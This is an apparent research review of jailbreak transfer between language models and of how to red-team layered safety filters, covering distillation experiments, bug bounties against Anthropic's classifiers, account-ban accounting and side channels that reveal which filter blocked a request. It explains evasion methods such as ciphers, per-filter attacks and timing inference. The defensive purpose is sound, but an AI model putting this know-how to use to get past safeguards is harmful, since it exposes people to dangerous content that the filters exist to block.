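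Angell and colleagues studied whether one can predict which models will share jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and ran each prompt ten times on each of 20 open-weight models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by the judge's average score over the ten answers. They counted it as successful on the target model if the best of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

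They measured the similarity of two models with harmless prompts only. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly in its activations. They did this for both models and compared the lists:

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either)

The result is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. Because the prompts are harmless, the models' safety training should have little effect on the measure.

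Jailbreaks that were strong on the source model were more likely to work on the target, and strength predicted transfer better when the two models were similar. No very similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also transferred well. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The team's transfer score is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that fails on the target. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. A target that is almost never jailbroken can still score near 1 if the few jailbreaks that work on it were also the strongest on the source. The score therefore measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts whether it will work on the target, not how often the target will fail. It also averages the two directions, so it can't show whether jailbreaks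 transfer better one way than the other.

### The distillation experiment

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as similar safety data. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues changed it in three pairs of models from different families by training the source to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. During this stage, they sent the target no harmful requests and did not change its weights.

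Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained source succeeded more often on the target than those that were strong on the original source. New attacks developed on the retrained source also transferred better.

This supports a causal interpretation because the researchers changed only the source model. The training data contained none of the target model's refusals, so the source could not have copied them.

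The results from the fixed set of jailbreaks still leave a gap in the argument. The target and its responses stayed the same, so retraining the source changed only which jailbreaks counted as strong on it. Retraining may have made the source a better guide to the target, as the researchers believe. It might also have made the source harder to jailbreak in general, so that only the most powerful prompts stayed above the threshold. A comparison with a source retrained on a third model's answers would separate these explanations. The newly developed attacks are less open to this objection, and I expect the main conclusion to hold.

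An attacker could prepare this way without sending the provider anything a harmful-content filter should catch. Anthropic's distillation filter on Fable 5 may also help somewhat against this.

The published version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* adds that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. It argues that this is because persona prompts use ordinary language, which models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Ciphers may also transfer less often simply because a model that cannot decode a cipher cannot answer the question inside it.

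### Models with the same training still differ

If similarity between models affects whether a jailbreak carries over, two models trained on the same data should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues tested this with 25 training datasets. They did three separate pretraining runs (the long first stage of training) on each dataset, then safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders. The 150 final models each had a billion parameters, and each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

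The researchers then correlated the models' non-refusal rates, prompt by prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. They corrected for this noise by dividing:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

Reliability here is how well a model's results agree with a repeat of the same test. If both reliabilities are 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.81 is corrected to 0.9. The last column below covers prompts that a model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten.

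| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in a different run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the loss came from starting a new pretraining run. Also changing the data had little further effect on which prompts worked, but it had a large effect on how often a model failed overall.

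A correlation of 0.78 between models trained on different data is still high. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. But the best attack was much less consistent. Of 91 attack templates, the best one on a given model remained the best in 67% of comparisons within a pretraining run, but in only 27% of comparisons between runs on the same data. Any ranking of attacks based on one model therefore partly reflects chance features of that model.

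These models are tiny by current standards, and retraining a frontier model several times to check whether the result holds at larger sizes would be very expensive. If it does, a provider should assume that old jailbreaks will carry over to an update built on the same pretrained model. A model from a new pretraining run needs a fresh search for weaknesses, because the old test set may miss the worst ones.

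*One Leak Away* (2025) used information inside a pretrained model to predict, with roughly 75% accuracy or better, which jailbreaks would transfer to its fine-tuned versions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents. Models from the same provider showed similar weaknesses, and attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to beat many others. A provider that finds a jailbreak on its best-guarded model should probably try it on every other route that day.

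### Images transfer much less than text

Vision-language models accept pictures and text, so an attacker can alter a picture slightly until it makes the model comply. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, developed such images with more than 40 open models. The images worked on the models used to make them but hardly ever on any other, even when the two models shared the same vision or language component. They transferred partially only between models with identical pretraining and starting weights but slightly different later data, and between successive saved versions of a single model.

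Gupta and colleagues propose that whether an attack carries over depends on where it acts. An attack on input data changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as text, whereas an attack on representations changes one model's internal numbers, which mean something else in another model.

They show the difference with a simple pair of networks. The first turns an input x into a list of activations φ(x) and multiplies these by weights w to get an output:

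f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network computes exactly the same function from rotated activations, with its weights rotated to match. If an attacker changes the input, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ to the activations, the first output moves by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. These are usually very different. For a random rotation and the most damaging possible δ, the effect on the second network is on average only about

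√(2 / (πH))

as large as the effect on the first, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations that is 1.2%, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. Attacks on the internal numbers of language models mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, but often worked across 13 closely related versions of one Llama 3 model. Text suffixes transferred between vision-language models, with success rates from 0 to 100% depending on the target model.

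Gupta and colleagues class an altered image as an attack on representations, although an image is also input data. They argue that the models they studied pass each image through an adapter, which translates it into the language model's internal numbers, and that every adapter does this differently. When they measured the models' activations just after the adapter, no two models represented images in closely similar ways. This is a decent explanation for models built with adapters, but they did not test models trained on text and images together from the start.

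I think the theory is compatible with the finding that similar representations explain transfer between text models, although the two seem to clash. Angell and colleagues measured similarity by comparing which prompts have activations close to each other, and rotating all the activations doesn't change which ones are close. Gupta's two networks would get a perfect similarity score of 1, even though an attack on one network's activations fails on the other. Models can organise ideas similarly while using different coordinates, and a text prompt needs only the shared organisation to transfer.

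Newer attacks may weaken the reassuring result about images. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that an attack on multimodal models, designed to transfer, had success rates of about 70% and 79% on two open models. Such attacks can use text as well as pictures, so these figures alone don't show that altered images now transfer. Schaeffer's result also has little bearing on pictures that simply show harmful content, like those in the English and Spanish tests described earlier.

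### How much the attacker's ability matters

A person or an AI model that writes jailbreaks can use the same skill on different targets, even if no single prompt carries over. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had AI models attack other AI models in more than 500 pairings. The attacker revised its prompts based on the target's answers, for up to 25 attempts per request. Because this design measures the attacker's strength rather than whether a prompt carries over, the results don't belong in the same matrix as the studies above.

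The team compared attacker and target by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and converted each score p into a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. Their median curve across targets was roughly

logit(success rate) = 1.5 × gap − 0.7

An attacker model that scores 50% on the test would succeed about 33% of the time against a target with the same score, and 10% of the time against a target that scores 73%. An attacker that scores 73% would succeed 69% of the time against a target that scores 50%.

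The curve fitted some families much better than others. Early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, so careful safety training can matter more than general ability. More capable models are also often newer, and their developers may simply have trained them harder to refuse. Still, providers have good reason to retest their older models whenever a much stronger open model appears, because those older models may still give attackers access to something worth protecting.

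A trained attacker can sometimes work against strong models it wasn't trained against, too. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker model trained against one frontier model could be reused against six others for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads.

### What this means for deployed systems

Recent tests suggest that jailbreaks from small open models also work on commercial systems, but less often than on other open models. *JailBound* (2026) tested prompts from one 14-billion-parameter model on many targets. The prompts succeeded least often on Anthropic and OpenAI systems, more often on Google's Gemini and most often on several open models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that transfer between open models was partial and depended on the direction, and that attacks that worked on weaker models did not necessarily work on stronger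 ones.

A low average transfer rate offers less protection when an attacker can try many prompts for free and needs only one to work. If each of 100 prompts borrowed from attacks on another model had an independent 2% chance of working, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The real figure would be lower because borrowed prompts tend to fail together, and sending 100 of them would probably set off a lot of flags.

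A bigger problem is that nearly all of these studies test a model's own refusals, while a deployed model may also have separate filters. Meade and colleagues left commercial models out of their main analysis because they couldn't see which filters were in use, and because the companies might have patched the models against known suffixes. A high transfer rate between two open models is therefore evidence about the training of those models, but weak evidence about a system like Fable 5.

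Suppose a jailbreak borrowed from another model overcomes a model's refusals for 30% of requests, and the filter in front of the model misses 10%. If the two are independent, 3% of requests get a harmful answer. The figure could be as high as 10%, if the model answers every request the filter misses, or as low as zero, if it answers none of them. The provider has to test the model and filter together to find the actual figure, and even then, testing a fixed prompt understates what an attacker who adapts could do.

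There is much less evidence about transfer between filters. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked tended to fail on the same requests, but this doesn't show that a single prompt can beat several filters. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models and found that encoded requests, such as those written in a simple cipher, impaired their judgement more than any other type of attack it tried. A cipher that the main model can decode and the filter can't is close to ideal for an attacker, so ciphers are not a minor threat even though they transfer poorly between models.

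Successful suffixes work partly by shifting the activations that a probe reads. A jailbreak that overcomes the model's refusals might therefore also weaken the probe, while a separate text filter would be unaffected. This is only a guess, but a provider with the necessary access could test it in an afternoon.

Angell and colleagues say their results support using separate filters. I agree with the recommendation, though their experiments don't test it. Providers could help by publishing transfer matrices for their filters alone, their models alone and complete routes. There is only one small public clue about Fable. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting its earlier approach, which suggests that the method carried over but the finished prompts did not.

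### Whether defences transfer

A provider with dozens of models would like to develop a defence once and use it on all of them. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether that works across 79 models. The defence was a single example of an attack followed by a refusal, placed before every prompt. They tried 220 such examples on each of 23 development models, picked the best for each, and applied it to 30 randomly chosen targets.

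To compare models, the researchers gave them the same questions, turned the answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and measured the distance between the models' averages. This method needs no access to a model's internals. Defences taken from one model worked less well on another as the distance between the two grew. A defence from the nearest development model did about 2 percentage points better than one from another model by the same provider. The same-provider defence did no better than one from a randomly chosen model, even though models from one provider often share weaknesses.

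The two-point gain is small, and the transfer test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Three well-chosen development models gave most of the benefit of having 23, which may be the more useful finding. When combined with the success rate on only ten test prompts, the same method was also good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. A provider could use it to decide which routes to test thoroughly first.

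None of this shows that separate filters transfer. A text filter is easier to move to another model than a probe is, because it can read the input to any model. But its miss rate may change after the move, since a more capable model can understand disguised requests that the old one couldn't.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes using transfer as a defence. Jailbreaks that beat a large model often work on smaller, weaker ones too, so a provider can test each prompt on small draft models before passing it to the large one. Ciphers are the obvious exception, because a draft model that can't decode the request will produce nothing harmful and the prompt will look safe.

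## Testing a set of filters against an attacker who adapts

A jailbreak borrowed from another model is often only the starting point for an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs or revises based on how the defence works or responds. To test how well a set of filters withstands such attacks, a defender has to have people or software attack it under conditions close to those a real attacker would face.

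### Why a list of known jailbreaks overstates robustness

The easiest test sends a fixed list of known jailbreaks through the filters and counts how many get past. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, is a standard test with fixed sets of prompts. Its predecessor, version 0.5, sent each system the same harmful requests with and without known jailbreak techniques. Fixed lists are useful for comparing products or checking that an update hasn't let old jailbreaks through again. They are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, because developers have often trained their filters on the same jailbreaks.

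*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection. On one small open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that scored very well against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which also covers jailbreaks, concludes that a defence should not be considered robust if its developers tested it only on fixed benchmarks. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI built a layered test system. An existing attack succeeded against it 0% of the time, an attack adapted to the layers succeeded 71% of the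 time, and one prepared without access to the target succeeded 33% of the time.

Google's tests of filters for Gemini show how a fixed list can also pick the wrong filter. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini models that they had prompted to act as filters. One test set applied public jailbreaks to a list of harmful requests. For another, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a fresh disguise for each request. These are some of the miss rates, with the share of harmless coding requests that each filter flagged:

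| Filter | Plain harmful requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguises missed | Harmless coding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% |

On known jailbreaks, the selected probe looks more than three times as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on new disguises it missed twice as many. The probe caught harmful requests more often when they were wrapped in a known jailbreak than when they were plain, possibly because the wrapping looked suspicious. The simple probe did worse on the known jailbreaks than on the new disguises, so a fixed list of known jailbreaks isn't always the easier test.

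Google calls the set of new disguises "adaptive", but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single attempt, without feedback. The team had also tried a version that revised its attempts, but it was not significantly better. An attacker who could see the probe's verdicts might do better, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into Gemini.

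Even some of the old jailbreaks got past each of the 16 filters in Google's main comparison. Fifteen filters missed at least 2.4% of them. The other missed 0.8%, but it was unusable because it also flagged 44% of very long, harmless coding prompts.

### Setting the rules

As with transfer, an attack success rate means little without the rules of the test. Studies differ in what they assume about the attacker, how many queries they allow and how they select results, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. A defender should therefore write down a plan before the test starts:

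| Decision | What the plan should fix |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | What testers learn about the filters, which should be at least what an outsider could find out |
| Query budget | Requests and hours, for each tester and in total |
| Feedback | Whether testers see which filter blocked them, and whether they learn if an answer counts |
| Account rules | Whether flags lead to bans, and how testers get a new account |
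| Success | How detailed an answer must be, and how many questions one jailbreak must answer |
| False positives | The share of harmless requests that the whole set may flag, measured on named traffic |
| Results | A separate attack on each filter and one on the complete route |

The testers' skill and motivation matter as much as their number. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a hypothetical developer worried about novice attackers. The testers are more skilled than the expected attackers, can buy jailbreaks on the black market, and may start with whichever harmful requests seem easiest. The developer pays them for success, and they own no shares in the company, because shareholders might prefer not to delay a launch. Apart from its normal patching, the developer avoids training the filters on the testers'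 attacks, because the filters could then become good at stopping only these testers.

The query budget largely determines whether a test finds anything. If each query has an independent chance λ of producing a successful jailbreak, the chance of at least one success in N queries is

1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−λN)

Suppose one query in 200,000 succeeds. A test with 20,000 queries will then find no jailbreak about 90% of the time, while an attacker who can send a million will succeed more than 99% of the time. Real attackers learn as they go, so their later queries should succeed more often than their first ones. A report that a test found no jailbreak should therefore state how many queries the test used.

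A test is stricter when testers get more feedback, because a real attacker who asks for a dangerous recipe can't easily tell whether the answer is right. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle this. The most realistic is to hide the correct answers from testers and penalise wrong submissions. A stricter option is to drop the penalty and let testers submit every five minutes. The strictest is to give them the answers in advance, so that they can see where the model went wrong. This also solves a practical problem, since testers who attack the same questions for months will learn the answers anyway.

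The success criterion can greatly change the result. In Anthropic's first large test, described below, an automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of those answers, but none answered more than five in full detail. The testers had found it easier to exploit the grader than to get past the filters. Many of the high-scoring answers were long and rambling and gained points through volume, and others came from questions reworded until they were nearly harmless.

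Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 hard science questions disguised in two ways that had beaten older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Testers who counted any answer as a successful attack would rate these two attacks as equally dangerous.

The false positive rate has to stay constant, or a filter could seem better only because its threshold was lowered. The defender should set the thresholds on harmless traffic before the test and keep them fixed. When filters run in series, the limit on false positives should apply to the whole set. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output filters. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under several limits, such as adding no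 more than half a percentage point of false positives on a public collection of longer chats. Measuring low rates takes a lot of harmless traffic. A filter with a true false positive rate of 0.1% will flag about 10 of 10,000 harmless conversations, but by chance the count could easily range from 4 to 17.

Counting wrongly blocked requests can miss some of the ways a defense hinders a system that acts on a user's behalf. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also measures how much useful work the defended system does compared with an undefended one, and how often it interrupts the user to ask for approval.

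### What testers found in Anthropic's filters

Anthropic ran its first large test on a prototype with an input filter and an output filter. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The testers knew how the system was built and were given ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten answered, and could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

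The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The test therefore showed that filters could stop skilled people from finding a universal jailbreak, but it did not show that they could do so while refusing few enough ordinary requests to be usable.

One report did seem to contain all ten answers, because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. A test that feeds text directly to a filter would miss a fault like this.

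The team then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share that worked on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

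Participants in a public test found a universal jailbreak within a week. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demo of the filters and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, adding cash prizes after two days. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total, or roughly 11 hours each. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question but did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

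The demo was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept setting off the filters and patched any weaknesses they found. But a real attacker can keep going for longer than a week.

### The newer filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) compares four systems by how often testers found a "high-risk" jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The compute figures are relative to the previous generation.

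| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

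The final system changed what happens when the first stage is suspicious. A probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, before squashing them into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

If the probe and the text filter disagree, the one that is much more confident can determine the result. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text filter's scores than two text filters' scores agreed with each other.

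Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The drop in computation is clearly very large. The refusal rate is also low, but it improves on the previous generation by less than the usual comparison with 0.38% suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

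The evidence for better robustness is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The combined result for the three newer systems is more convincing, with 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced half of the questions, gave testers examples with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the testers, so the newer filters may have improved more than the table suggests.

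The choice of testers mattered even more. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty that finds nothing is good evidence that people like its participants can't break the filters, but much weaker evidence that a well-equipped specialist can't. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends having outside parties gather or check the evidence, and repeating the assessment after launch as new jailbreaks appear.

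### Testing each filter and the complete set

Results for single filters help a defender decide what to fix. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of prompts from their first bounty and replayed it on systems with different layers:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| The same, with an input filter | 2% |
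| The same, with input and output filters | 0.5% |

Replaying old attacks on a smaller set of filters is another fixed test. In this one, the input filter seems to provide most of the protection and safety training very little, but the testers had written the prompts to beat the complete system, often by watering down the questions. That is probably why only 16% succeeded on a model with no safeguards, which would have answered nearly any plain question. Someone attacking the safety-trained model alone would write different prompts and do far better than 14%.

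Measuring a filter properly requires a new attack designed for that filter, like those Alotaibi and Ahmed used. They lacked the resources to run an adaptive attack on one of their seven safeguards, and they mark it as an exception. Other defenders could mark such exceptions too, since an unmarked non-adaptive result beside six adaptive ones would make that filter look like the best of the seven.

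Testers then need to attack the complete route separately. The test is harder on the filters if testers see which filter stopped them instead of only a refusal, because they can then work through the set one filter at a time. A defender with time for only one human test should probably run it on the complete route with the highest estimated miss rate, and use automated attacks for the individual filters.

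### Counting the bans

Account rules, such as whether test accounts can be banned, can matter more than anything else in the test plan. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack succeeded against two deployed filters using accounts exempt from bans. It needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5.

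A test that exempts the attacker from bans measures how strong the filter is, but not how hard the deployed system is to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter flags half of an attacker's queries and the provider bans an account after 100 flags. An attack with 660,000 queries would then use up 3,300 accounts. If each new account takes an hour to set up, the bans add 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. If each takes a minute, the bans add only 55 hours with the same filter.

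Banning testers during the test isn't a good solution either. They would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and a weak filter might go unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the two separately. In the main test, nobody loses an account, but testers learn when they would have been banned and take a time penalty. A second group of testers works out how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a replacement account, and experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't use. The results then combine into one figure:

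total time = time spent attacking + (would-be bans × time per replacement account)

A report can show all the parts. Here are two routes, again with invented numbers:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of attacking before a universal jailbreak | 40 | 25 |
| Would-be bans | 2 | 30 |
| Hours per replacement account | 4 | 4 |
| Total hours, with bans | 48 | 145 |

Route A has the stronger filters, but Route B is much harder to attack in practice because the attacker sets off so many flags. This advantage depends on how long it takes to replace an account. If a replacement takes 15 minutes, the total is 40.5 hours for Route A and 32.5 hours for Route B, which makes Route B the weaker one. The two routes are equal at about 32 minutes per account. Publishing only the total would hide how much of Route B's protection depends on the identity checks.

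The time penalty gives testers a reason to avoid flags, as a careful attacker would. Without it, they might choose a fast, noisy method that would fail in real use and never look for a slower one that would work. The formula assumes that every replacement account is equally hard to get, although an attacker might buy them in bulk or find that the provider becomes more suspicious each time.

The test also has to account for patching. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates its filters every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every question on the list answered before the next update, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. The test therefore updates the filters after every three successful answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

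A provider can go one step further and estimate what the delay does to an attacker's chances. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and would use Q of them a day if there were no safeguards. Getting past the safeguards for all r takes an extra E(r) days. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

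A project that uses 60 answers, at two a day, takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to have the same chance of success. The developer combines this with estimates of how long attackers will keep trying, how many there are and how much damage a success would do, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It works best for projects that take weeks and require many answers. If a few answers can do serious damage, the attacker may finish before the provider bans the account or patches the filter, so the number of hours needed to find the first jailbreak matters most.

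## Limiting what a blocked request reveals

The time an attacker needs to find that first jailbreak depends partly on how much each failed attempt reveals. A system can return a numerical score, identify the filter that acted, or report only that the request was blocked. The table lists these options from most to least useful to an attacker, with the reason an honest user might want each one.

| What the user sees | What an attacker learns | What an honest user gains |
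|---|---|---|
| A score | Whether a small change helped, even if the request still fails | Developers can set their own thresholds |
| Which filter acted | Which obstacle to work on next | The user knows which topic caused the problem |
| Only that something blocked the request | Whether this version got through | The user knows to look for help elsewhere |

Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a rewording lowers a request's score from 0.98 to 0.91. The filter still blocks the request, so an attacker would have to see the scores to know that the rewording helped and is worth keeping.

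A yes-or-no result carries much less information. If a share p of an attacker's requests fail, each result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when half the requests fail. When 99% fail, it is about 0.08 bits, so a strong filter gives away very little per attempt if it returns only the outcome.

### Why it matters which filter acted

An attacker who can see which filter blocked a request can work on the filters one at a time, which takes far fewer attempts than beating them all at once. Suppose a prompt must pass two filters in series, and a random change to it has a 1% chance of getting past each. An attacker who sees only the final result needs a change that beats both filters at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts on average if the filters' misses are independent. An attacker who can see which filter acted can find a change that beats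 filter A, keep it, and then work on filter B, which takes about 200 attempts on average. With a third filter, the averages rise to about 1,000,000 attempts for the first attacker and 300 for the second.

In practice, a change that beats one filter can spoil another part of the attack. McKenzie and colleagues sometimes got less useful answers after combining the parts. Their two attacks succeeded 71% and 33% of the time, but the gap doesn't show exactly how much it helps to know which component acted. In the stronger attack, they could see this, but they also practised on the target itself. In the weaker one, they picked the best candidates by checking them against each of the target's filters separately.

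They also found that real products exposed which component had blocked a request. Anthropic's API disclosed this for Claude Opus 4, and outsiders could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive responses.

### How well outsiders can tell a filter from a refusal

Answering every blocked request with a bland "I can't help with that" does not hide much. In July 2026, Hackett and Garraghan's *Behind the Refusal* tested whether someone with no knowledge of a system could tell from its responses if it had a separate filter. The researchers combined nine filters, six ways of reporting a block and three main models into 162 systems, and sent each one 40 prompts, ten of them harmless, according to a summary also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026) from Mindgard, the security company that ran the study with Lancaster University.

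They detected the filter in all 162 systems and never reported one in the unfiltered controls. On 100 new prompts, they distinguished filter blocks from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98%, and made no mistakes for five of the nine filters. A simpler method that looked only at the technical format of the responses found 67% of the filters. Another, an AI judge that read the text, found 86% but also reported a filter in a third of the controls.

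The researchers chose harmful prompts that were likely to set off a filter without provoking the model to refuse, which probably made the filters easier to detect. Even so, a provider should assume that a patient outsider can work out which layer responded, unless its own tests show otherwise. The format and wording of responses revealed more than their timing did, and are also much easier to fix.

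A provider can hide the source of a refusal from users and still see it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that a filter's block replaces the model's answer, so whoever runs the system can use existing logs to count filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. When they put harmful requests inside images, a system with an image-reading filter refused 100 out of 100, and the same model with a text-only filter refused 91. The image-reading filter was responsible for 99 of the first system's refusals, while the text-only filter was responsible for none of the second's because it never received the images.

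An outside tester who saw only identical refusals would conclude that the two filters were almost equally good. Providers that make refusals look alike should therefore give trusted testers the labels they withhold from the public.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Withholding scores is the least disruptive measure, since few ordinary users would miss them. Developers who moderate their own websites do use scores, however. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) used OpenAI's Moderation API, which returned scores in 11 categories of harm, to study the company's DALL·E image generators. A provider can offer a scoring service like this and still keep scores private for the filters that guard its models, provided those filters aren't closely related to the one behind the service.

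To make refusals look alike, McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the main model write the refusal whenever a filter blocks a request. This takes little extra computation because refusals are short. The larger drawback is that users no longer learn why the request failed, and a developer's software can't use the reason to choose another model.

Timing is more expensive to hide. A request blocked by the first filter usually gets a response sooner than one blocked by the last, and Villa and colleagues used response times to work out the order of the filters in DALL·E. McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. If filters would otherwise stop 5% of requests before the model answers, this adds roughly 5% to the computing bill. Running every stage also lets the provider see whether the later filters would have flagged the same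 requests.

Cascades make this worse, since a request that goes on to the second stage takes longer than one that the first stage clears. To remove the difference, the provider would have to run both stages on every request. In the cascade described earlier, whose first filter used a third as much compute as the second, that would raise total compute from 43% to 133% of what running the second filter alone would use.

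Delaying responses takes less computation than doing unnecessary work, but random delays don't help much. Villa and colleagues explain that an attacker can repeat a request until the shortest times become clear. They propose drawing a time at random from the usual range for successful answers and holding each refusal until that much time has passed. To check feasibility, they showed that DALL·E's response times for successful requests followed standard statistical curves closely enough to imitate. The method fails if a filter has already taken longer than the time drawn, and a user whose harmless request is refused has to wait as long as they would for a finished image.

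They also suggest remembering rejected requests for a limited time and refusing exact repeats immediately. This saves computation and makes it harder for attackers to average out noise, but a request blocked by mistake stays blocked until the memory expires. A small change to the wording would probably get around this check.

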